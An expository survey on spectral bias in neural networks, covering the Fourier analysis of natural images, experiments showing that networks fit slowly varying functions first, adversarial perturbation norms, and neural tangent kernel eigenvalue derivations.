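# Frequency bias in neural networks and the use of fine image detail that people ignore

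## What frequency means for an image and for a function

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to labelled examples. From 2018 onward, researchers described what these networks learn in terms of frequency. They found that networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. They also found that image classifiers use fine detail and texture that predict the label but that people do not notice. Both findings are relevant to a well-known weakness: a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can make an accurate classifier label a dog as a car.

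In the first finding, "frequency" describes a function whose input is a picture, while in the second it describes the picture itself. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, complain of "wide misconceptions" about this among researchers, so this section explains both senses from the beginning.

### An image as a sum of waves

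A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. (A colour image is three such grids.) One can also write the same image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds these waves. For an image of N by N pixels with brightness I(x, y), it is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

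The whole numbers u and v are the numbers of cycles a wave completes across the width and down the height of the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size is the wave's amplitude (how strong the stripes are), and its angle is the wave's phase (where the stripes fall). Adding all the waves together reproduces the original image exactly.

The spatial frequency of a wave is $f=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, in cycles per image. A wave of two cycles per image has two broad light bands and two broad dark ones. The finest possible stripes alternate single light and dark pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side.

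The square of the amplitude is the power, and a plot of power against frequency is the power spectrum. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies except zero is proportional to the variance of the pixel values, so we can measure the share of an image's variance in a given band of frequencies. The power spectrum leaves out phase, so two images with the same power spectrum may show entirely different things. The textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* notes that an image without its phase can become completely unrecognisable.

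Filtering an image keeps some of its waves and removes the rest. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) use the usual method. They transform the image, set every component outside a chosen square of the spectrum to zero, and transform back. Low-pass filtering uses a square that covers the low frequencies, and the result looks blurred. High-pass filtering keeps the high frequencies instead, which leaves outlines and grain on a flat background. Because the waves add, the low-pass and high-pass versions of an image for the same cutoff sum to the original.

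### The power law of natural images

Photographs of the natural world have power spectra of similar shape. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, digitised six photographs of scenes in England and Greece, none with buildings or roads, and averaged each spectrum over all directions. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Field pointed out that this is what we would expect if scenes have the same statistics at every viewing distance. Stepping back from a scene shrinks everything in it, which moves its variance to higher frequencies. The spectrum keeps its shape only if the band from f to 2f contains the same variance for every f.

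A band whose upper frequency is twice its lower one is an octave, and the equality of octaves follows in one line. The 1/f² law concerns the power of a single wave, one pair (u, v), and there are more waves at high frequencies than at low ones: those near frequency r lie on a ring of circumference 2πr. Adding up the rings from f to 2f gives

$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{A}{r^2}\,2\pi r\,dr = 2\pi A\ln 2$$

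where A sets the overall contrast of the image. The starting frequency f has dropped out.

White noise, by contrast, which comes from adding an independent random number to every pixel, has the same power c at every frequency. Its total power between frequencies f and 2f is therefore 3πcf², which quadruples with each octave.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested people and networks on 224-pixel images with noise in one-octave bands. The centres of the bands ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, a span of six octaves. The table gives the shares of variance for an ideal 1/f² image and for white noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio if the noise has a tenth of the image's variance.

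| Octave (cycles per image) | Share of image variance | Share of white-noise variance | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 to 3.5 | 16.7% | 0.07% | 2,275 |
| 3.5 to 7 | 16.7% | 0.3% | 569 |
| 7 to 14 | 16.7% | 1.2% | 142 |
| 14 to 28 | 16.7% | 4.7% | 36 |
| 28 to 56 | 16.7% | 18.8% | 8.9 |
| 56 to 112 | 16.7% | 75.0% | 2.2 |

The sum leaves out the corners of the spectrum, where diagonal waves exceed 112 cycles. The image has a sixth of its variance in each octave, while the noise has three quarters of its variance in the highest octave. The ratio of signal to noise therefore falls fourfold with each octave, and about a thousandfold from the lowest octave to the highest. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) measured the same kind of decline on real images, using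 disturbances that each had a tenth of the clean image's energy.

Single photographs follow the 1/f² law only loosely. Field had already named exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Arjen van der Schaaf and Hans van Hateren tested how well the model fits in a much larger survey, published in 1996. Van der Schaaf's 1998 thesis, *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, covers the same ground and reports that total power and its fall-off both vary considerably from image to image, and with direction inside one image. In *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001) analysed 133 outdoor photographs from van Hateren's collection and found that the fall-off exponent for power averaged 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The 2022 paper *Nature in motion* cites steeper values, with exponents for amplitude that typically run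 from 0.8 to 1.6 and average about 1.2, which is equivalent to an average of about 2.4 for power.

These differences in exponent matter for how variance is divided among octaves, but hardly at all for the signal's decline relative to white noise. With an exponent of 2.4, the top octave would hold only a quarter as much variance as the bottom one, and with 1.88 it would hold one and a half times as much, so "equal octaves" is a rule of thumb. The signal falls relative to white noise by a factor of 3.7 per octave at an exponent of 1.88 and 5.3 at 2.4, and no exponent in the published range comes near to reversing that decline.

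The law is least certain at the finest scales. Reinhard and colleagues fitted their slopes to the lower half of the frequencies they computed, because noise and the limits of the camera may affect the upper half. *Multiscale relevance of natural images*, a 2023 paper, found an exponent of 2.0 at low frequencies in a savanna photograph but attributed the shape of the spectrum at high frequencies to calibration, optical blur or later processing. The detail a classifier finds in the top octave of a photograph therefore comes partly from the equipment.

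### Classifiers and training

Here x stands for all the pixel values of an image, and θ for the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The classifier is a function that turns x into a probability p(y | x; θ) for each class y, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, −log p(y | x; θ), where y is the correct class. Cross-entropy is zero when the correct class has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

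Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the average loss L over some training images would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training can make the network use any property of the pixels that lowers the loss on the training images, because nothing in this rule refers to objects, outlines or textures.

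Most experiments in this field use one of two network designs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier layers, so values deeper in the network depend on larger parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and in every layer mixes these lists in proportions that depend on what the patches contain.

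### The frequency of a function

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines frequency as a measure of how fast outputs can change with respect to inputs, which covers both images and functions. For an image, the inputs are pixel positions and the outputs are pixel values. For a classifier, the input is an entire image and the output is a probability or a score.

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the two using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A network that distinguishes zeros from ones is a function on that space, and its Fourier transform has 784 frequency coordinates, instead of the two for an image. Each coordinate describes how quickly the output varies as the brightness of one pixel changes. A low-frequency function changes gradually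 as one image morphs into another, while a high-frequency function may rise and fall many times.

The two kinds of frequency can come apart completely. Take a detector for the finest possible checkerboard in a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by +1/224 or −1/224, alternating like the squares of a chessboard, and adds up the results:

$$D(I)=\frac{1}{224}\sum_{x,y}(-1)^{x+y}\,I(x,y)$$

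This detector is as extreme as possible in image frequency, since it responds only to the wave with 112 cycles across and 112 down. But D is a linear function of the pixels, so its output changes at a constant rate along a straight path from any image to any other. Its Fourier transform over the space of images is concentrated entirely at frequency zero, and only a constant function varies more slowly.

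Conversely, a high-frequency function can depend only on low-frequency image content. Let m be the average brightness of an image, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the output be sin(200πm). This function depends only on the image's zero-frequency component, the coarsest one, yet it goes through a hundred full cycles as m rises from 0 to 1.

The claim that a network "prefers low frequencies" is ambiguous unless it specifies spatial frequency or function frequency. According to He and colleagues, networks learn low function frequencies first, but the order in which they learn spatial frequencies depends on the statistics of the dataset.

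### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) stress in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that to a person the altered image still clearly belongs to its original class. The attacker finds δ by following a gradient, as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping δ within a limit. Adversarial training puts such perturbed images into the training set, generating new ones as the weights change, so that the network learns to classify them correctly.

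Researchers state the limit on δ as a norm, and two norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the standard bound is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about three per cent of the range. An attacker may change all 3,072 values by that amount at once, which gives an l2 norm of up to 1.74. An l2 bound of 1.74 would permit the same change, but also a drastic change to one or two pixels. The l2 norm is useful for studying frequency because, by Parseval's theorem, it is the same, up to a constant factor, whether it is calculated from pixel values or from wave amplitudes.

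A small, well-chosen perturbation can move the checkerboard detector's output a long way. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 typically moves it by about 0.03, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Adding 8/255 to every pixel on a "white" square and subtracting it on every "black" one gives a perturbation with practically the same l2 norm, but nothing cancels, so the output moves by 7.0, which is 224 times as far. Xu and colleagues mention that high function frequencies might produce adversarial examples, but a function can be this sensitive to a small perturbation without them, since the detector has no high function frequencies.

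### The puzzle

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks first learn low-frequency functions, which "vary globally without local fluctuations". In the same year, Yin and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on filtered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection usually sorted into 1,000 classes. A high-pass filter had removed so much that people could barely see the remaining detail, but the classifiers still got more than half of the images right. Researchers say that networks depend on high frequencies, even though networks learn low frequencies first.

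The two claims can both be true, since one concerns functions and the other concerns images, and a function that varies very slowly can still depend on very fine detail. But it is not obvious why training that starts with the slowest functions should produce classifiers that depend on the faintest part of the image. In a 1/f² image, a typical wave in the top octave has about a thousandth of the power of one in the bottom octave, and noise hides it first.

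## 2018–2019: experiments show that networks fit slow variation first

In June 2018, Rahaman and colleagues circulated a paper reporting the bias towards slowly varying functions, which they named spectral bias. In July, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) described the same effect in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* and named it the frequency principle.

Both groups wanted to explain why neural networks work on new data. A network with more weights than training examples can fit those examples in countless ways, and most of the resulting functions would be useless on new data. Yet training tends to find a useful one. This is less surprising if gradient descent reaches slowly varying functions first and the functions worth learning mostly vary slowly.

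### Ten sine waves

The cleanest test uses a function of a single number z between 0 and 1. Rahaman and colleagues built a target from ten sine waves with random phases φ:

$$\lambda(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),\qquad k_i=5,10,\dots,50$$

They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points, which gives even the fastest wave four points per cycle. They then trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce the 200 values, using 80,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, because the usual practice of drawing a few at a time would have added randomness. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided the strength of each wave by its strength in the target. A ratio of 1 meant the network had learned that wave.

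When all ten waves had amplitude 1, the network fitted them in order from slowest to fastest. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so missing the fastest wave now added a hundred times as much error as missing the slowest. The order still stayed the same, on average over ten runs with different phases, which rules out the explanation that training removes the largest error first.

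Low frequencies also survive random changes to the weights better. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on waves of equal amplitude with frequencies from 10 to 50, added a random vector of a given length to its weights, and measured the spectrum again, averaging over 100 random directions. The high-frequency waves weakened at smaller perturbations than the low-frequency ones did. They concluded that a high-frequency wave requires many weights to be finely tuned to each other, so few weight settings produce one. They also proved a version of this, showing that among all weight settings below a given size, the share that produces noticeable power above frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² once k is large.

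### Noise in the labels of handwritten digits

Nobody can compute a full Fourier transform over the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, so the tests on digits had to be indirect. Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of digits with target values 0 and 1, and added noise to each target:

$$\tau_k(x)=\tau_0(x)+\beta\sin(k\|x\|)$$

Here τ₀ is the true label, β the strength of the noise and ‖x‖ the l2 norm of the image's pixel values. They trained on the noisy targets and measured the validation loss on separate images with clean labels.

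Stronger low-frequency noise in the training labels raised the best validation loss. Stronger high-frequency noise barely changed it, but the best value came early in training, and validation loss then rose while training loss kept falling. This happens because the network first fits the slowly varying part of its target. With high-frequency noise, that part is mostly the true label, so the error on clean labels falls until the network begins to fit the noise. The network fits low-frequency noise along with the true label, so there is no good point to stop training.

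"High frequency" is relative here. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ‖x‖ cannot exceed 28. The group's example of a high-frequency wave, k = 0.5, completes only slightly more than two cycles between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Their next test measured the spectrum more directly. They calculated the similarity of every pair of training images with a Gaussian function of the distance between them, and took the eigenvectors of the resulting table. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every image. The leading eigenvectors give similar images similar numbers, and later ones vary more abruptly. For 50 evenly spaced points on a line, the eigenvectors roughly match sine waves of increasing frequency, so their order can be used as a proxy for frequency. The group added label noise that was stronger along later eigenvectors. The network matched the clean target at about the 200th iteration,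 when the validation loss was lowest, and fitted the later eigenvectors afterwards. The validation images were the training images with clean labels, so the minimum shows when the network began to fit noise, not how well it handled unfamiliar digits.

In 2018, Xu and colleagues found the same dip with one-dimensional data. They trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a sine wave rounded into steps, and the test loss reached its minimum when the network had learned the wave's main frequency. Engineers routinely stop training once the validation loss starts to rise, and both groups' results suggest why this works when the noise varies quickly.

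### The spectrum of a function made of flat pieces

The network in the sine-wave test consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs max(0, u), so it outputs u when it is on and zero when it is off. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided regions, with one linear formula in each. Where two regions meet, the output can change slope but does not jump.

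With one input, the spectrum follows from the creases alone. Suppose the slope of f jumps by $s_j$ at the point $t_j$. The second derivative of f is then zero everywhere except for a spike of size $s_j$ at each $t_j$. Differentiating twice multiplies a Fourier transform by −k², so

$$\tilde f(k)=-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j s_j\,e^{-ikt_j}$$

The strength of any wave is at most the sum of all the slope changes divided by k².

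Rahaman and colleagues derived the equivalent for d inputs:

$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=\sum_{R}\frac{\mathbf w_R\cdot\mathbf k}{i\,\|\mathbf k\|^2}\;\chi_R(\mathbf k)$$

The sum runs over the regions R. The vector $\mathbf w_R$ holds the slopes in a region, and $\chi_R$ is the Fourier transform of the function that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. This transform falls as $k^{-d}$ in almost every direction, but only as $k^{-1}$ perpendicular to one of the region's flat sides, because the function does not change along the side. The fraction in front adds another factor of $k^{-1}$. The network's spectrum therefore falls as $k^{-d-1}$ in almost all directions, and as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in directions perpendicular to a crease. For MNIST images, the exponent is −785 in most directions. These rates describe the limit of large k, and the spectrum may look quite different at moderate frequencies.

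The same formula may explain why networks learn high frequencies late. The coefficients in front of the powers of k cannot exceed the number of regions times the network's steepest slope, and that slope cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so this limit rises gradually, and the network cannot fit high frequencies until it has risen far enough. In the sine-wave test, the group saw the spectral norms grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. They also trained networks on a single sharp spike, whose spectrum is equally strong at every frequency. A tight cap on the size of the weights kept the network from learning the high frequencies. Adding layers helped it learn them much more than widening the layers did.

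I find no gap in the algebra, but a ceiling only limits what a network can do at a given moment.

This argument does not show that training fits slow waves quickly, and it assumes that the network starts out less steep than its target. Rahaman and colleagues also show that a small change in the weights can alter a wave of frequency k by at most a constant divided by k, because moving a crease multiplies its term in the one-input formula by k, which turns 1/k² into 1/k. This limits how fast training can change the wave, but it too is only an upper bound. Later work on the neural tangent kernel gave actual learning rates.

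In 2019 Xu and colleagues made a related argument for networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function whose spectrum falls exponentially. For a unit with input weight w, frequency k contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to

$$A(k)\,e^{-\pi|k|/(2|w|)}$$

where A(k) is the error that remains at that frequency. With w = 0.5, the exponential favours frequency 1 over frequency 5 by a factor of about 290,000. With w = 2 the factor is only 23, so the argument depends on small weights. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, proved theorems for networks with many layers, other kinds of unit and a large class of losses.

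In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rely on the bias to pick out smooth functions in theoretical physics. They used tanh and another smooth activation function because ReLUs gave less smooth results, as expected from a spectrum that falls as a power of the frequency k instead of exponentially.

### The frequency principle

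Xu and colleagues started in 2018 from the target sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 so that it became a staircase. They sampled it at 600 points and tracked the relative error at each frequency:

$$\Delta_F(k)=\frac{|\hat h(k)-\hat f(k)|}{|\hat f(k)|}$$

where h is the network's output and f the target. The errors at the main frequencies vanished in order from low to high, although the faster waves were the stronger ones before rounding. The group saw the same order with tanh and ReLU units, in networks from one layer deep to tens of layers, and with several versions of gradient descent.

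A 2018 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 reduced the problem to one dimension by projecting every image onto the first principal component, the direction in pixel space along which the images differ most. Low frequencies again converged first. The network had to predict the class number, from 0 to 9, which is an arbitrary scale for CIFAR-10 classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. In 2019 Xu and colleagues repeated the test on single outputs of ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy and found the same order.

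One direction out of thousands is thin evidence, so the 2019 paper adds a test that covers all directions at once. It splits the labels y into a slow part and a remainder, where the slow part is an average over nearby images:

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/(2\delta)}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/(2\delta)}}$$

A larger δ averages over a wider neighbourhood and leaves only slower variation. The group split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the relative errors of the slow and fast parts during training. The slow part converged much faster for every δ they show, including in VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

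Relative error can make a network appear biased toward low frequencies even when it learns all frequencies equally fast. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studied networks that learn to solve a physical equation and found cases where the absolute error was the same at every frequency, but the relative error was larger at high frequencies because the true solution was weaker there. This problem could affect the image experiments, because low frequencies dominate the labels of both datasets, but not the sine-wave tests, where the fast waves were at least as strong as the slow ones.

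The order also depends on how training starts. In 2018, Xu and colleagues fitted a staircase function twice, drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one run and 10 in the other. Both networks fitted the 600 training points, but between those points the network with small initial weights was accurate, while the one with large initial weights fluctuated wildly. The training points did not constrain very fast variation, so the second network kept the fast variation it had started with. Engineers normally use small initial weights, which is one reason the bias is so common.

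A network's bias toward slow functions hurts its accuracy when the correct function is fast. The parity function multiplies together a list of inputs that are each +1 or −1, so changing any one input reverses the sign of the result. In 2019 Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible lists of ten inputs, and it failed on the rest. With so few samples, a fast function can look like a slow one, an effect called aliasing, and the network fits this false slow pattern first.

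### The contrast with classical solvers

Numerical analysts have long used iterative methods with the opposite habit. Xu and colleagues compared a network with one of these, the Jacobi method, on the one-dimensional Poisson equation −u″ = g, where g is known and u is not. The Jacobi method divides the line into n intervals and repeatedly replaces each value of u with the average of its two neighbours plus a term from g. If the error has the shape of a wave with k half-cycles along the line, each round multiplies it by

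$$\lambda_k=\cos\frac{k\pi}{n}$$

Averaging neighbouring values reduces rapidly varying errors much faster than slowly varying ones. With n = 1,000, it halves the error at k = 100 in about 14 rounds but takes about 140,000 rounds to halve the error at k = 1. The network, trained on the same equation, removed the slowly varying errors first.

The two methods therefore complement each other. The group trained a network just long enough to capture the low-frequency part of the solution, then used the result as the starting point for the Jacobi method, which quickly removed the remaining high-frequency errors. Switching too early left low-frequency errors that the Jacobi method could barely reduce, and switching too late wasted time because the network learned high frequencies slowly.

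The plain Jacobi method reverses the networks' order only in the lower half of the frequencies, where it reduces error faster as frequency rises. Because λ has the same size at k and n − k, the method is as slow at the highest frequency as at the lowest. The 2019 preprint contrasted networks with most conventional iterative schemes, but in the abstract of the 2020 journal version Xu and colleagues named only the Jacobi method.

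The bias is a practical obstacle for people who solve equations with networks. In *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning*, Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) describe how classical multigrid methods reduce errors evenly at all frequencies by moving between fine and coarse grids. They judge that networks do not yet match these methods, but point out that including derivatives of the output in the loss is a partial remedy. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so such a loss gives high-frequency errors more weight.

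### Data on a curved surface

Rahaman and colleagues found an important limit to their result. Real data seldom fill the input space, and researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A function can vary quickly along such a surface while varying slowly in the space around it.

To test this, the group bent a line into a flower with L petals in the plane:

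$$\gamma_L(z)=\left(1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi Lz)\right)\left(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z\right)$$

With L = 0 the curve is a circle. The target was again a sum of ten sine waves in z, now with frequencies from 20 to 200, but the network received the two coordinates of the point on the curve instead of z. As the number of petals increased, the spectral bias weakened and the network learned the fast waves more easily. Accuracy also rose with the number of petals in a classification version, where the network predicted which of two classes a wave assigned to each point.

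The chain rule explains the effect. Take a wave in the plane with frequency vector **k**. As z increases, the wave's phase at the point γ(z) changes at the rate

$$l=\mathbf k\cdot\gamma'(z)$$

The target's frequency in z is measured along the curve. The same slow wave in the plane becomes a faster wave in z when the curve covers more distance per unit of z. The circle has a length of about 6.3 and the flower with 20 petals about 41, so each cycle of a 200-cycle target is spread over roughly six times the distance on the flower, and the network can fit it with slower variation in the plane.

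Using a different first layer can reverse this order. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes a toy case in which the first layer converts the input into waves with frequencies around a chosen value, and the network learns frequencies near that value before low ones.

### What remains open for images

Nobody knows the shape of the surface on which natural images lie, so the flower experiment doesn't show how slowly the "cat or dog" function varies. If the surface winds enough, the labels might alternate rapidly along it and still be easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues looked for this effect with digits. They assigned random labels both to MNIST images that a second network had reconstructed from 64 numbers each and to random points on a flat 64-dimensional surface. The network learned the random labels more easily on the images, as the theory predicts. However,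 the two sets of points differ in their distribution as well as their curvature, among other things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fitting the data on the surface also does little to constrain a network's output in the space around it. In the flower classification task, two networks that differed only in their random initial weights both classified points on the curve almost perfectly but gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane. An adversarial perturbation may well move an image off the surface into such a region.

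In one experiment, the group altered some CIFAR-10 images so that a classifier assigned them to a wrong class, then searched for paths through pixel space between pairs of images with the same predicted class. For every pair, they found a path that stayed within that class, and the paths were only about 3% longer than straight lines. An altered frog image classified as an aeroplane is thus connected to real aeroplane images rather than isolated from them. This is consistent with a slowly varying function, though the experiment did not measure the function's frequency. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, still described the evidence for spectral bias as coming mainly from theory and simplified experiments, and then measured the bias in modern image classifiers.

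None of these tests measures spatial frequency. The easiest to misread is the one in which Xu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a photograph by predicting each pixel's brightness from its position. The network learned the coarse layout first and the detail later. In that task the function is the picture, so function frequency and spatial frequency coincide, but they don't for a classifier. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about convolutional networks, whose filters act on the image and not on the function that the network computes.

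A thought experiment shows that how quickly a function varies from one image to another is distinct from the spatial frequencies within each image. Shuffling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same random order would turn broad strokes into fine speckle, greatly changing the spatial frequencies. But it would preserve the norm of each image and the distance between any two images, so the label noise, the eigenvectors and the averages over nearby images would also stay the same. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, starts from random weights that don't depend on pixel position. It would therefore learn the shuffled digits in the same way as the originals, fitting slowly varying functions first.

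## 2019–2026: why gradient descent learns low frequencies first

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which gives the learning speeds that the arguments from creases and small weights could not provide. It lets mathematicians replace a very wide network with a linear model whose entire training follows from one matrix.

### From one training step to a rate for each pattern

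The derivation is short, and Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, give a clear version. Suppose a network f(x; θ) trains on n examples with squared error, and let $r_j=f(x_j;\theta)-y_j$ be its error on example j. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)$$

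If the step is small, the output at any input x changes by the gradient at x times the change in the weights:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,r_j,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

K is the neural tangent kernel. Its value for two inputs is large when the same weight changes move the network's outputs for both in the same direction. Correcting the error on one input then also changes the output for the other.

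K normally changes as the weights change. In a very wide network it hardly does, because thousands of weights share the work and each needs to move only a little, which leaves the gradients almost as they were at the start. With K fixed, write **K** for the table of values $K(x_i,x_j)/n$ and **r** for the list of errors. Then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}=(I-\eta\mathbf K)\,\mathbf r_t$$

Each eigenvector of **K** is a pattern of errors across the training examples that a step rescales without changing its shape. If $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue and $c_k$ the amount of that pattern in the error, then

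$$c_k(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\,c_k(0)\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}\,c_k(0)$$

A pattern with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because at rates above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ the error in the fastest-learned pattern grows.

The formula also explains why networks in the sine-wave experiments still learned the slow waves first when the fast waves were ten times as strong. A tenfold larger error adds only $2.3/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Learning time grows with the logarithm of a wave's strength but is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

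### Sine waves on a circle

So far nothing here mentions frequency. It enters once we know the eigenvectors, and the easiest case is a network with two inputs whose training examples lie evenly around a circle. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, give the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum). For two inputs separated by an angle φ between 0 and π, it works out as

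$$\kappa(\varphi)=\frac{3(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+2\sin\varphi}{2\pi}$$

This is 1.5 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. It depends only on the angle, so applying it to evenly spread data amounts to taking the same weighted average around every point. Such an average turns a sine wave into a weaker sine wave of the same frequency:

$$\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\kappa(|u|)\cos\big(k(\varphi-u)\big)\,du=\lambda_k\cos k\varphi,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\kappa(|u|)\cos(ku)\,du$$

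Sine waves are therefore the eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalues are the kernel's Fourier coefficients. The eigenvalues fall as frequency rises because the kernel is a broad hump, which averages away a fast wave more completely than a slow one. How steeply they fall depends on the hump's sharpest feature. This hump has a crease at φ = 0, which makes the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency.

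Working out the integral gives, for even k from 2 upward,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{k^2+5}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}$$

and exactly zero for k = 3, 5, 7 and so on. The zeros have a simple cause. A ReLU's output is equal to u/2 + |u|/2. Without a bias, the first half adds up to a linear function, which has frequency 1 on the circle, and the second half takes the same value at opposite points, which only even frequencies can do. No amount of training will teach such a network a wave with three cycles.

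Bias terms remove this restriction. Cao and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Basri and colleagues of two-layer networks with biases in which only the first layer is trained. If the biases start at zero, the kernel is (1 + cos φ)(π − φ)/2π. Its eigenvalues are 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upward and (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k. The table gives the training time for each frequency as a multiple of the time for frequency 1.

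| Cycles around the circle | Both layers train, no biases | First layer trains, with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | never | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | never | 56 |
| 10 | 345 | 217 |
| 20 | 1,455 | 887 |

If the eigenvalues fell exactly as 1/k², frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1. The real ratios are two to three times larger because the linear part of the network speeds up learning of the lowest frequency. The rule is nearly exact between frequencies 10 and 100, where the ratio is 103 for a network with biases.

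### More inputs, steeper decline

With more than two inputs, the circle becomes a sphere and spherical harmonics replace sine waves. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k in the inputs, restricted to the sphere, with any part that a lower-degree polynomial could reproduce removed. Degree 1 harmonics are linear, degree 2 harmonics are quadratic, and higher-degree harmonics change sign more often across the sphere. As on the circle, spherical harmonics are eigenfunctions of the kernel because it depends only on the angle between two inputs, which stays the same when the sphere is rotated.

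Cao and colleagues proved lower bounds on the eigenvalues. Let d be the number of inputs (one more than the d in their paper). When k is much larger than d, the eigenvalue for an even degree k is at least a constant times $k^{-d}$. On the circle, where d = 2, this recovers 1/k². The bound falls as 1/k³ with three inputs and as 1/k¹⁰ with ten, so with ten inputs, doubling the frequency multiplies the upper bound on training time by about a thousand.

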